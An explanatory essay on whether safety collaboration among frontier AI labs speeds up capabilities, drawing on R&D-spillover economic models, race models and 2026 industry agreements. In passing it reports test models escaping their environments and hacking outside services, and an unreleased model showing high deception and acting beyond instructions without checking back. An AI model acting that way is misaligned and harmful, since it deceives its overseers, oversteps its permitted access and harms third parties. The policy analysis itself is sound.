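# When safety collaboration between frontier AI labs speeds up capabilities

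## What do rival AI labs share for safety, and what would count as speeding up?

Competing AI developers that work together on safety may also help one another build more capable systems sooner. People in the field disagree about whether this happens, how much, and whether it matters. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing common safety measures for several weeks, and the heads of all three companies publicly favoured slower development.

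*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three had posts at OpenAI, explains why rivals have reason to cooperate on safety. The staff and money a company puts into testing a system and curating its data could have gone into building a less constrained system faster, so a careful company risks losing ground to a careless one. The loss is largest where being first brings large rewards. Each company might prefer that everyone took more care, yet none gains by taking care alone. The paper lists joint work on shared research and engineering problems as one of the solutions.

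Sharing safety work could also speed up capabilities. A company that needs less staff and money for safety can use the rest to build more capable models, and what its researchers learn from a rival may be useful for capabilities too. Some people think this cancels out the safety gains from cooperation. Others think the effect is small, or that the gains justify it.

### The basic terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The most relevant ones here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI research arm is Google DeepMind.

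Askell and colleagues use "safety" for research that aims to prevent accidents and to make AI systems function as intended and behave in ways people want. They treat security separately, as keeping outsiders from attacking, co-opting or misusing a system. The labs' exchanges cover both, so safety research here includes security.

A model that functions as intended and behaves as people want is both safer and a better product. If a safety team finds a way to make a model follow long instructions faithfully, the same method will probably help the model finish long tasks for paying customers. A capability gain that is a by-product of safety work is called a capability externality. Not all safety work has one. For example, better security on the servers that hold a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) does not make any model smarter.

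Capability progress is the rate at which the best models become able to do more or harder tasks, whether or not anyone releases them. So a company that climbs from fifth place to third doesn't change this rate unless its climb makes the leaders move faster. A model counts from the day it exists, even if the company waits six months to release it.

A spillover is knowledge that one firm produces and another uses without paying its full cost. Economists measure it with a spillover rate, β, which is the share of one firm's research result that also benefits its rival. At β = 0 the rival gains nothing, and at β = 1 it gains as much as if it had done the work itself. Spillovers happen even without an agreement, because researchers publish papers and change jobs, and anyone can study a product once it is on sale. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market late sometimes do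 better than pioneers, partly because they use the front-runner's research without paying for it. So β is already above zero before any two labs sign an agreement. If an agreement raises it from 0.3 to 0.5 (invented figures), the agreement accounts for only the 0.2 increase.

### What passes between the labs

The three main forms of collaboration are joint research, shared evaluations and the movement of staff. In joint research, people from two companies work on the same problem, or the companies pool results or budgets. Each company learns the other's methods directly. It also learns what failed, which can save it months of trying the same things.

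Shared evaluations are tests that one lab runs on another's model, or that several labs run in common. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. The testers learn a rival model's strengths and weaknesses, and the rival learns how they tested it.

Labs don't usually plan for staff to move between them, but a researcher who leaves for a competitor takes along a great deal of undocumented know-how. People who care about safety change labs too. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", had earlier worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

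Labs also agree on standards and share threat information, both of which probably transfer less technical knowledge. A standard might set which tests a company runs before release, or how soon it reports an accident. It would affect speed mainly by changing schedules and taking up staff time. Threat information consists of warnings like those a US Senate bill would shelter from antitrust law, which concern loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Labs also warn each other about distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

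### The arrangements from 2023 to late 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on the safety of the most advanced models. The following year, a wider group of developers made voluntary promises in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks, and to have both their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming.

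In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, partly to pay for the computing power needed for large-scale testing. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Lehane compared this to airlines helping each other on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

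The Straits Times reported that the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company not involved in the talks, had accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan by the three companies for their own standards body, without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Authority's rules would reportedly cover pre-release tests, the reporting of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors, but nobody had specified its enforcement powers. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order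 for it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and in early December a launch remained unconfirmed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through the two-page text. It asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

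- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) during training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
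- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that repairs happen.

The clause on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump told reporters it was morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord leaves open whether some of these terms should later become law.

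The economist Gan (2026) stresses in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Seventeen days earlier, the head of one signatory had asked for such a limit. In Gan's mathematical model of competing labs, the Accord does not slow the race because each lab gains as much as before from getting ahead. That result follows almost directly from the lack of penalties or a speed limit, so it depends on the assumption that nothing else in the Accord changes what a lab gains from speed. The model does not cover how well the audits would work.

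The formal agreements of 2026 cover controls, tests and reporting. Neither the Accord's four layers nor the Authority's reported functions include sharing research results. If technical know-how passes between the labs, it does so through side conversations, joint projects or people who change jobs.

### Why speed is hard to measure

Three quantities commonly stand in for speed, and they can move independently.

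Benchmark scores are the easiest measure of progress to find. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, and better models usually score higher. But scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. If two labs share their testing tools, both their models may score higher even though neither model has changed. Scores understate progress near the top of the scale, where a much stronger model can gain only a point or two because few tasks remain unsolved.

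Release dates depend on commercial and safety decisions as much as on a model's abilities. If labs replaced their own six-week tests with a shared two-week test, a finished model could launch a month earlier with no change in its abilities. An outside audit could delay the same launch.

Ideally, one would know what the best model inside each company can do on a given day. The companies know this at least roughly, but outsiders mostly do not. The Accord's internal controls include monitoring capabilities during training, which would produce something close to a record of this. However, as Gan notes, the Accord does not require companies to publish the audit results.

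Counterfactual acceleration is the difference between the date a capability arrived and the date it would have arrived without the collaboration. No one can observe it directly, because even a complete record of internal capability shows only what happened. A simple before-and-after comparison will usually mislead, because so much else changes at the same time. For example, Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months. Under that assumption, two labs that begin sharing research in January have four times as much computing power by the following January, and would have sped up a good deal without sharing.

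Gan's model is also useful for showing what a month of acceleration consists of. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins with a model able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that puts half its computing power into capability research gets through this period in 18 months. If $x$ is the share of computing power that goes into capability research, and $T(x)$ the number of months the period then takes, Gan's formula with its numbers filled in comes to

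$$2^{T(x)/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\,\left(2^{18/12} - 1\right)$$

The left side is the factor by which research capacity grows over the period, since capacity doubles every 12 months in the model. On the right, 0.5 is the reference research share and 18 is the corresponding number of months. The equation uses a square root because quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace. Suppose the lab halves its research share to 25 percent. The bracket on the right is about 1.83. Halving $x$ multiplies this by the square root of two, giving 2.59, and adding one gives 3.59. Capacity takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor.

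So halving the effort causes a delay of only about four months. A slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage, which makes up for much of the loss. A 10 percent rise in research spending therefore does not imply a 10 percent gain in speed.

How much time a capability gain saves also depends on when it happens. In the same calibration, a lab needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and 3 months for the second, because stronger models help with the research. Gan's equations imply that if a rival's know-how lets the lab skip one hundredth of the scale, the period ends about nine days sooner if the skip happens at the start, and less than one day sooner if it happens near the end, when research is ten times as productive. The inputs are an illustrative scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of any real lab, but the time saved should depend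 on timing under other inputs too.

### An accounting in months

Counterfactual acceleration has several sources, and some of them pull against each other. One can write the net effect of a collaboration as

$$A = C + E + R - D - L$$

with every term in months, measured for one particular capability at the frontier. A positive $A$ means that the capability arrives earlier than it would have without the collaboration.

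$C$ is technical carry-over: the time saved because the shared safety knowledge itself makes models stronger or research quicker. Capability externalities enter here.

$E$ is the change in the labs' own research effort, and it can be positive or negative. Labs may work harder because development now looks safer or because a rival has caught up. They may also reduce their effort, for instance if sharing shrinks the lead they could gain.

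$R$ is the effect of earlier release on capability progress. Capabilities can advance without a release, so an earlier launch counts only through its effects on further development: revenue that buys chips, user data, and what rivals learn from studying the product. If the collaboration delays releases, $R$ is negative.

$D$ is the researchers and computing power that the collaboration diverts from capability research to safety. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, so $D$ is zero if the extra computing power for safety comes entirely from the customers' share.

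$L$ is what would have leaked anyway. The rival might have learned the same things a few months later from a published paper or a new employee, with much the same effects on models, effort and releases. Including $L$ avoids attributing those effects to the collaboration.

The sum is an approximation, because the terms interact and effort converts into months in a way that is far from linear. The approximation works best for changes that are small compared with the whole development time.

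Suppose two leading labs pool a method that trains models to check their own reasoning, which both labs wanted to use to catch errors and deception. Suppose also that, without the pooling, models would become capable of running a month-long software project unsupervised 24 months from now.

| Months of acceleration (all figures invented) | Labs push harder | Labs ease off | Method leaks at once anyway |
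| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical carry-over | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Change in own research effort | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Earlier release | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Effort diverted to safety | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Would have leaked anyway | −2 | −2 | −4.5 |
| Net acceleration | +1 | −1 | −1.5 |

The capability comes in month 23 if the labs push harder and month 25 if they ease off, even though the method and everything the labs learned from each other are the same in both cases. In the last column, the method would have spread immediately with or without an agreement, so none of its effects are due to the collaboration, which affects speed only by using up research time.

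People who disagree about acceleration are often looking at different rows. If one person says a safety method made models markedly better and another answers that everybody would have had it by spring anyway, both may be right, because the first is talking about the three months of carry-over and the second about leakage. The change in research effort is probably the hardest row to fill in from public evidence, because it depends on how managers respond to a rival's progress and to their own sense of danger. In this example, that row alone determines whether the first two columns come out positive or negative.

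## What do economic models of joint research predict?

It is hard to observe how cooperation changes labs' research effort, but economists have modelled the same problem in other industries since the 1980s. Much of that work builds on a small model in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). They were thinking of programmes like Japan's VLSI chip project, in which companies shared early-stage research but still competed for customers. In the model, cooperation can lower or raise research spending, depending on the spillover rate β. An increase may be surprising, since members of such programmes stop duplicating each other's work.

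### Two firms, two decisions

Two firms sell the same product. If together they make $Q$ units, the price is $a - bQ$. Each firm starts with a unit cost of $A$, which is less than $a$, and research brings the cost down. If firm $i$ does $x_i$ units of research and its rival does $x_j$, firm $i$'s unit cost is

$$c_i = A - x_i - \beta x_j$$

Research costs $\gamma x_i^2/2$, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. The firms first choose how much research to do. Then, knowing both amounts, they choose how much to produce.

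It is easiest to solve this backwards. Once costs are fixed, each firm picks the output that earns it the most given what the other produces, which leads to

$$q_i = \frac{(a-A) + (2-\beta)x_i + (2\beta-1)x_j}{3b}$$

The coefficient on the rival's research is $2\beta - 1$ because that research affects the firm in two ways. Each unit of that research lowers the firm's own cost by β, which counts double in the output formula. It also lowers the rival's cost by a full unit, which makes the rival a tougher competitor and counts once, with a minus sign. So a rival's research hurts the firm when β is below one half and helps it when β is above one half.

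A firm's profit works out to $bq_i^2$ minus its research bill. If the firms choose research separately, each keeps adding research until the last unit only just pays for itself. With both firms doing the same amount $x$, that condition is

$$\frac{2(2-\beta)}{9b}\Big[(a-A) + (1+\beta)x\Big] = \gamma x$$

and solving for $x$ gives

$$x_{\text{separate}} = \frac{(a-A)(2-\beta)}{4.5b\gamma - (2-\beta)(1+\beta)}$$

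Now suppose the firms choose research jointly, to maximise their combined profit, but still compete on output. Each unit of research now also counts for what it does to the partner. That adds $2\beta - 1$ to the $2 - \beta$ at the front of the condition, making $1 + \beta$:

$$x_{\text{joint}} = \frac{(a-A)(1+\beta)}{4.5b\gamma - (1+\beta)^2}$$

Two firms do more research when they decide on it together than when they decide separately if $1+\beta$ exceeds $2-\beta$, or β is above one half. Below one half, each firm's research mostly takes business from the other, so firms deciding together agree to do less. A firm deciding alone when β is above one half holds back because so much of the benefit goes to its competitor, and deciding together removes that reason.

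### The model with numbers

This example uses $a - A = 100$, $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 4$, with $A$ large enough that costs stay positive. "Cost reduction" means the total fall in each firm's unit cost, $(1+\beta)x$. It is the closest thing in the model to technical progress.

| Spillover rate β | Separate: research per firm | Separate: cost reduction | Joint: research per firm | Joint: cost reduction |
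| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 28.6 |

Suppose the firms start at β = 0.2 with no agreement. If they agree to pool all their results but keep separate budgets, β rises to 1 and research per firm falls from 11.4 to 6.25. Each firm now gets everything the other discovers, but both do so much less research that the total cost reduction falls from 13.6 to 12.5. If they also set their budgets jointly, research per firm rises to 14.3 and the cost reduction to 28.6. So pooling results need not speed progress, and in this example it does so only if the firms also coordinate their budgets.

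In the column for separate budgets, the cost reduction is symmetric around β = 0.5 because it depends on β only through $(2-\beta)(1+\beta)$. Complete openness (β = 1) therefore produces as much progress as complete secrecy (β = 0). An agreement that raises β from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the cost reduction from 14.0 to 14.3, but raising it further to 0.7 would undo the gain. Full pooling reduces progress more when there are three firms, with the cost reduction falling from 12.8 to 10.3, because each firm's research helps two competitors.

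Firms may want an agreement that slows their research. When they pool results but keep separate budgets, each firm's profit rises from 1,177 to 1,328 because its research spending drops from 258 to 78. So rivals' willingness to share doesn't show that sharing speeds up research.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also work out what happens if the firms collude on output, which is roughly what Cohere's chief accused the large American labs of planning. With results pooled, the cost reduction rises further, to 33.3, because firms that don't compete on price keep more of what their research earns. Customers get 22 percent less output than they would if the firms cooperated only on research. This kind of full collusion leads to more research than full competition when β is above 0.41, according to the correction that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in their erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative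 R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, published two years later. A cartel in the product market could in principle be a faster innovator.

### Pooling results versus coordinating budgets

Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) distinguished two forms of cooperation between firms, sharing research results and coordinating research spending. This gives four regimes: neither, coordinated spending only, shared results only, and both. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, gives their names for the last three as an R&D cartel, a research joint venture and a joint venture cartel, respectively. Firms can coordinate spending without a common fund if each chooses its own budget with the others' profits in mind.

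Kamien, Muller and Zang also apply the spillover to research spending, whereas the 1988 model applies it to finished results. In the 1988 model, if two firms each discover ten units' worth of savings and share everything, both get twenty. In Kamien, Muller and Zang's model, two firms that share everything are like a single firm with both budgets, so they face diminishing returns on their combined spending. The worked example can be redone this way by letting the combined spending buy research at the same quadratic cost.

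| Regime | Cost reduction if results add up | Cost reduction if spending adds up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cooperation (β = 0.2) | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Coordinated spending only (β = 0.2) | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Shared results only (β = 1) | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| Both (β = 1) | 28.6 | 12.5 |

Doing both produces the most progress in either column, but it more than doubles progress in one and adds only about an eighth in the other. Sharing results alone reduces progress slightly in one column and by nearly half in the other.

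Amir (1998), in *Modelling Imperfectly Appropriable R&D via Spillovers*, compares the two models and argues that the 1988 one is invalid when spillovers are large. The version published in 2000 softens this to "of questionable validity" and traces the problem to increasing returns. Because costs are quadratic, when β = 1 two firms that each do half of a research programme and swap results spend half as much in total as one firm doing all of it. That is only plausible if their results never overlap. The 28.6 therefore probably describes two labs whose discoveries are entirely different, and the 12.5 describes a case without this saving.

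An earlier paper, *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz, 1986), also finds a disadvantage to sharing results alone. It examines royalty-free cross-licensing, under which firms let each other use their inventions without payment. This makes research more efficient, because more firms use each result, but it lowers the amount of innovation. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) describes the arrangement as an agreement to share results but not costs. A firm that can count on its rival's results gains less from making a discovery and loses less by not making one.

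Katz found that industry-wide agreements to share both the costs and the results of a project do the most good in basic research, rather than product development. They also do more good when competition between the firms' products is weak and when knowledge would leak anyway. In Hinloopen's version of the model, if firms compete by choosing quantities, coordinating budgets raises research once β exceeds half the degree to which their products are substitutes, measured from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The threshold is therefore the familiar 0.5 for identical products and 0.25 for products halfway between unrelated and identical. It is higher if firms compete on price. For two firms whose products are substitutes to degree 0.8, the threshold is 0.4 under quantity competition and about 0.59 under price competition.

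A single industry-wide venture may not be best either. Kamien and Zang (1993) show in *Competing Research Joint Ventures* that splitting it into two rival ventures sometimes lowers prices.

### Learning from a rival takes research too

These models assume that a firm can use a rival's results without effort, but reproducing someone else's method usually takes work. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assume that firms do research partly so that they can learn from competitors, universities and government labs. The ability to use outside knowledge that they gain this way is called absorptive capacity. If a lab needs its own experiments to understand what a rival shares, it has more reason to do research when the rival is more open. Cohen and Levinthal show that spillovers can therefore encourage research across an industry, whereas the traditional result is that they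 discourage it.

Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, turn this into a general model, with a number δ for how hard a rival's research is to absorb. At δ = 0 it is free to use, and at δ = 1 it is useless. In one version they discuss, the amount of a rival's research that a firm can use is

$$y_i = (1-\delta)\,x_i^{\delta}\,x_j^{1-\delta}$$

so a firm that does no research can use nothing. Replace $x_j$ with $y_i$ in the original cost formula and set δ at 0.3, which lets two equal firms use 70 percent of each other's work. Without cooperation, at β = 0.2, the cost reduction is 14.4. Pooling results while keeping separate budgets raises it to 22.3, where before it had lowered it. The reversal needs very little friction, since pooling already comes out ahead at δ = 0.03. Some of that sensitivity is surely due to the formula, in which the first bit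 of a firm's own research is extremely valuable for learning.

Coordinating budgets as well now reduces the figure from 22.3 to 19.1, because even with everything shared, each unit of a firm's research helps the rival only about 40 percent as much as it helps the firm itself, which is below the one-half threshold. Leahy and Neary prove more generally that when absorbing knowledge is costly, a firm's own research is worth more to it and the effective spillover is smaller. They conclude that this weakens the case for encouraging joint ventures, but they were studying economic welfare under coordinated budgets. When rivals share results but set their budgets separately, the same mechanism weakens the main reason to expect a slowdown.

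### Fitting the model to AI labs

AI labs mostly try to make better models rather than cheaper ones, but "cost reduction" in the 1988 model can also represent capability gains, as long as every customer values each gain equally. In that model, a firm that makes its product worth one dollar more to every customer is in the same position as a firm that cuts its unit cost by one dollar.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways labs could collaborate, which fall under different regimes. Exchanging alignment methods is sharing results. Pooling computing power for safety work combines part of the labs' budgets. Agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold is closer to coordinating spending without sharing results, the regime with the smallest cost reduction in the worked example. Current practice looks most like a partial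 version of sharing results only, since the labs exchange some safety findings and each sets its own capability budget.

Only part of a safety result helps capability. Suppose a tenth of what a lab learns about making models more capable comes from its safety work, and two labs pool that tenth completely while a fifth of the rest leaks as before. Then β for capability rises from 0.2 to 0.28. Progress increases by about 2 percent if results add up and are free to use, and by 5 percent if they add up but are moderately hard to absorb (δ = 0.3). If spending adds up instead, progress falls by 5 percent. So at this level of carry-over, the economic models predict changes in different directions, but all the changes are small.

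If half of what matters for capability came from safety work, β would rise to 0.6 and the corresponding changes would be +4, −24 and +27 percent. How much safety work carries over to capability therefore strongly influences the size of the effect, but has much less influence on its sign.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's erratum offers some help in guessing β. Generic early-stage research spills over more than applied development, and agreements raise the rate among their members. A rate of 1 corresponds to perfect communication, for example in integrated laboratories. The labs are nowhere near that. A technique for detecting deception in any language model is fairly generic, though, and may spread more easily than, say, the details of one company's training setup.

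The calculation above doesn't separate kinds of research, so sharing a little slightly weakens a lab's incentive to do any research. A real lab could cut back only on the work it has to share. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that run shared and private projects side by side, which is closer to the labs' situation. In that model, information sharing between partners also helps their private research, and the two kinds of research reinforce each other. With two firms, shared projects make up between 20 and 80 percent of all research, and a larger part when spillovers are higher. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, likewise draw on Cohen and Levinthal's idea that spillovers can make firms' research efforts complements. If labs are like this, sharing safety work would tend to increase capability research too, even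 if the budgets were kept strictly separate.

### A race, and labs with different secrets

The 1988 model leaves out timing, although frontier labs care a lot about being first. Firms in the model choose how large an improvement to make, and they gain no advantage from making it before their rivals.

Katz and Ordover have a version in which firms compete for a single prize. With two firms, suppose that research which raises one firm's chance of winning by one point changes the other's chance by $s$ points. Let $\ell$ be what the loser gets as a fraction of what the winner gets, negative if losing leaves a firm worse off than if nobody had won. Deciding jointly then raises research only if

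$$s + \ell > 0$$

For rivals that keep their research secret, both numbers are usually negative, because one firm's progress makes the other less likely to win and losing is costly. Such firms would agree to do less research. If knowledge flows freely, one firm's progress can also raise its rival's chances, and even the loser may get something it can use, so the firms would agree to do more. This is much the same pattern as the one-half threshold, and it is reassuring that it also holds in a race. However, it still applies to firms that decide jointly how much research to do, and AI labs do not.

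Other race models add a shared risk of catastrophe and can give quite different answers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that development has no direct cost, so firms don't slow down to save on research, as they do in the worked example. Gan finds that labs would slow down drastically if they published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead of the others.

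The models may also understate how much labs could gain from pooling research when they know different things. *A small observation about the AI arms race*, a short forum comment, imagines that the top labs have stopped publishing and that their security prevents leaks. Each lab then accumulates insights the others lack. Combined, these insights might allow much stronger models than any one lab could train. If the labs decided to cooperate when artificial general intelligence seemed near, capabilities could jump.

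In a hypothetical example, suppose two labs each have ten tricks, six of which both know, and each trick cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by 10 percent. Pooling gives each lab four new tricks, which together reduce the requirement by 34 percent. If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, this reduction equals about three and a half months of growth. If the labs already had nine tricks in common, the gain would be under a month.

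In this example, the benefits of the tricks add up, but some real tricks may depend on each other to be useful. A lab that can generate endless practice problems for a model but can't grade the answers has little use for the problems, and its rival may have a good grader but no problems to use it on. Swapping would help both labs far more than either tool was worth alone. The 1988 model rules this out, because with β at most 1, a result can never be worth more to the rival than to the firm that produced it.

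The model also leaves out secrets that the firms already have. Both start from the same cost $A$, and sharing applies only to research they have yet to do. Pooling slows progress in the model only by reducing this future research. Existing secrets come from work already done, so a one-off exchange of them would speed up both labs immediately, and would discourage further work only if the labs expected to keep sharing.

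The comment presents this as a possibility, without evidence. The scenario requires labs to hold different secrets, and secrets don't stay different if researchers move between labs and companies study each other's products. The labs would also have to exchange capability secrets, which the formal agreements of 2026 don't cover. But the scenario isn't far-fetched given OpenAI's stated policy. Felstead quotes the company's charter, which says that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". That assistance would presumably include technical know-how that OpenAI had until then kept secret.

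## Do labs go faster when safety becomes cheaper?

The models of joint research don't include accidents, so the firms in them never hold back for fear of one. Frontier labs sometimes do, so a shared safety result can change their speed even if it teaches them nothing about building stronger AI systems.

Shared safety work can speed up a lab in two ways. First, an unsolved safety problem may be keeping the lab from releasing a finished model or continuing a training run. If a rival supplies the solution, the lab goes ahead sooner. Second, even if no particular problem is holding it back, the lab may choose to develop faster because each step has become less dangerous, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it can cancel some or all of the safety gain.

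### Safety as a limit on release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets safety conditions for developing and deploying models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

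On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). This strength seems to have been closely related to the model's faults, as Jain explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

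When a lab keeps to a rule like this, the release date is whichever comes later, the day the model is good enough to sell or the day it is safe enough:

$$t_{\text{release}} = \max(t_{\text{capable}},\ t_{\text{safe}})$$

Suppose a model is otherwise ready on 1 October, but its safety work will take another seven weeks. A shared method that saves three weeks of safety work brings the release forward by three weeks. A method that saves ten weeks brings it forward by only seven, because the rest of the model isn't ready before 1 October. If the safety work was already going to finish first, the method doesn't change the release date. Several problems can also delay the same model. GPT-6.1 Astra had at least two, so fixing deception alone might not have been enough.

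OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a perfect fix in September could have brought a model of this class to customers at most about two months earlier. The effect on capability progress ($R$ in the accounting in months) would have been smaller, since GPT-6.1 Astra already existed inside the company. This case isn't isolated, however. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that stricter safety requirements are slowing the company's releases.

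Safety problems affect capability progress more directly when they stop training. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had critical cyber capabilities. It said it would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

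OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Many other research jobs had to wait until OpenAI could move them to better-isolated computers, and safety and alignment work went first. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Beaumont reports that OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models in late September.

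A purely defensive result could have sped up capability research in this case. A tested design for isolating research computers doesn't make any model smarter, but if a rival had given OpenAI one in July, some of the paused jobs could have resumed earlier. This would have saved at most two weeks for the runs in the two-week pause, though it might have saved more for the largest run. Smaller-scale training continued throughout, so the company's overall progress was probably delayed less than the paused runs were.

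Shared methods can also save computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system, which looks for problems such as unauthorised access and data theft, uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it). If, as an extreme case, this overhead applied to all of a lab's capability research, a research share of 50 percent would fall to an effective 41.7 percent. In Gan's calibration, the lab would then need 19 months for the takeoff period instead of 18. Eliminating the overhead would therefore save a month at most, and halving it would save about half a month.

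How much time a shared fix saves also depends on how firm the limit is. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. If competitive pressure would have led the company to release a flawed model after a month anyway, the fix brings the release forward by a month at most, and its main effect is that customers get a safer model. By contrast, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under a rule like that, unsolved safety problems could stop progress at many more points, and shared solutions could restart it.

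### How competition can use up a safety gain

Risk compensation can occur without a rule or a stalled model. The political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors study it with their safety-performance tradeoff model, in which competing developers balance their systems' capability against safety. Greater performance improves a developer's chance of beating its rivals but makes a disaster more likely. After a safety breakthrough, developers can keep the extra safety or trade it for performance, and competition pushes them towards performance.

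A small game of the same type, with invented numbers, shows how far this can go. Two labs compete for a prize. Each chooses a level of performance, $p_1$ or $p_2$, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. Safety knowledge is $s$, and the chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins both labs falls as total performance rises relative to $s$. The first lab's expected payoff, as a fraction of the prize, is

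$$\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}\; e^{-(p_1+p_2)/s}$$

Each lab raises its performance until the better odds of winning no longer make up for the added danger. Two equal labs each stop at $p = s/2$, so their total performance is $s$ and the probability of disaster is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63 percent.

That probability doesn't depend on $s$. If a breakthrough doubles safety knowledge, both labs double their performance. They still have equal chances of winning, and the risk is still 63 percent. Both labs would be safer if neither moved ahead, but each gains by moving ahead if the other doesn't.

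Labs already working at the limit of performance, however, can't turn extra safety into speed, so they keep all of it. Suppose $s$ is 10 and each lab would like a performance of 5, but its chips and know-how allow only 4. The risk is 55 percent. When $s$ doubles to 20, the labs would like to reach 10 but still can't get past 4, and the risk falls to 33 percent. If the limit were 8 instead, they would speed up from 5 to 8, and the risk would fall only from 63 to 55 percent.

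The complete offset in this game follows from the assumption that danger depends only on the ratio of performance to safety. If extra performance also cost money, labs would convert less of the gain into performance.

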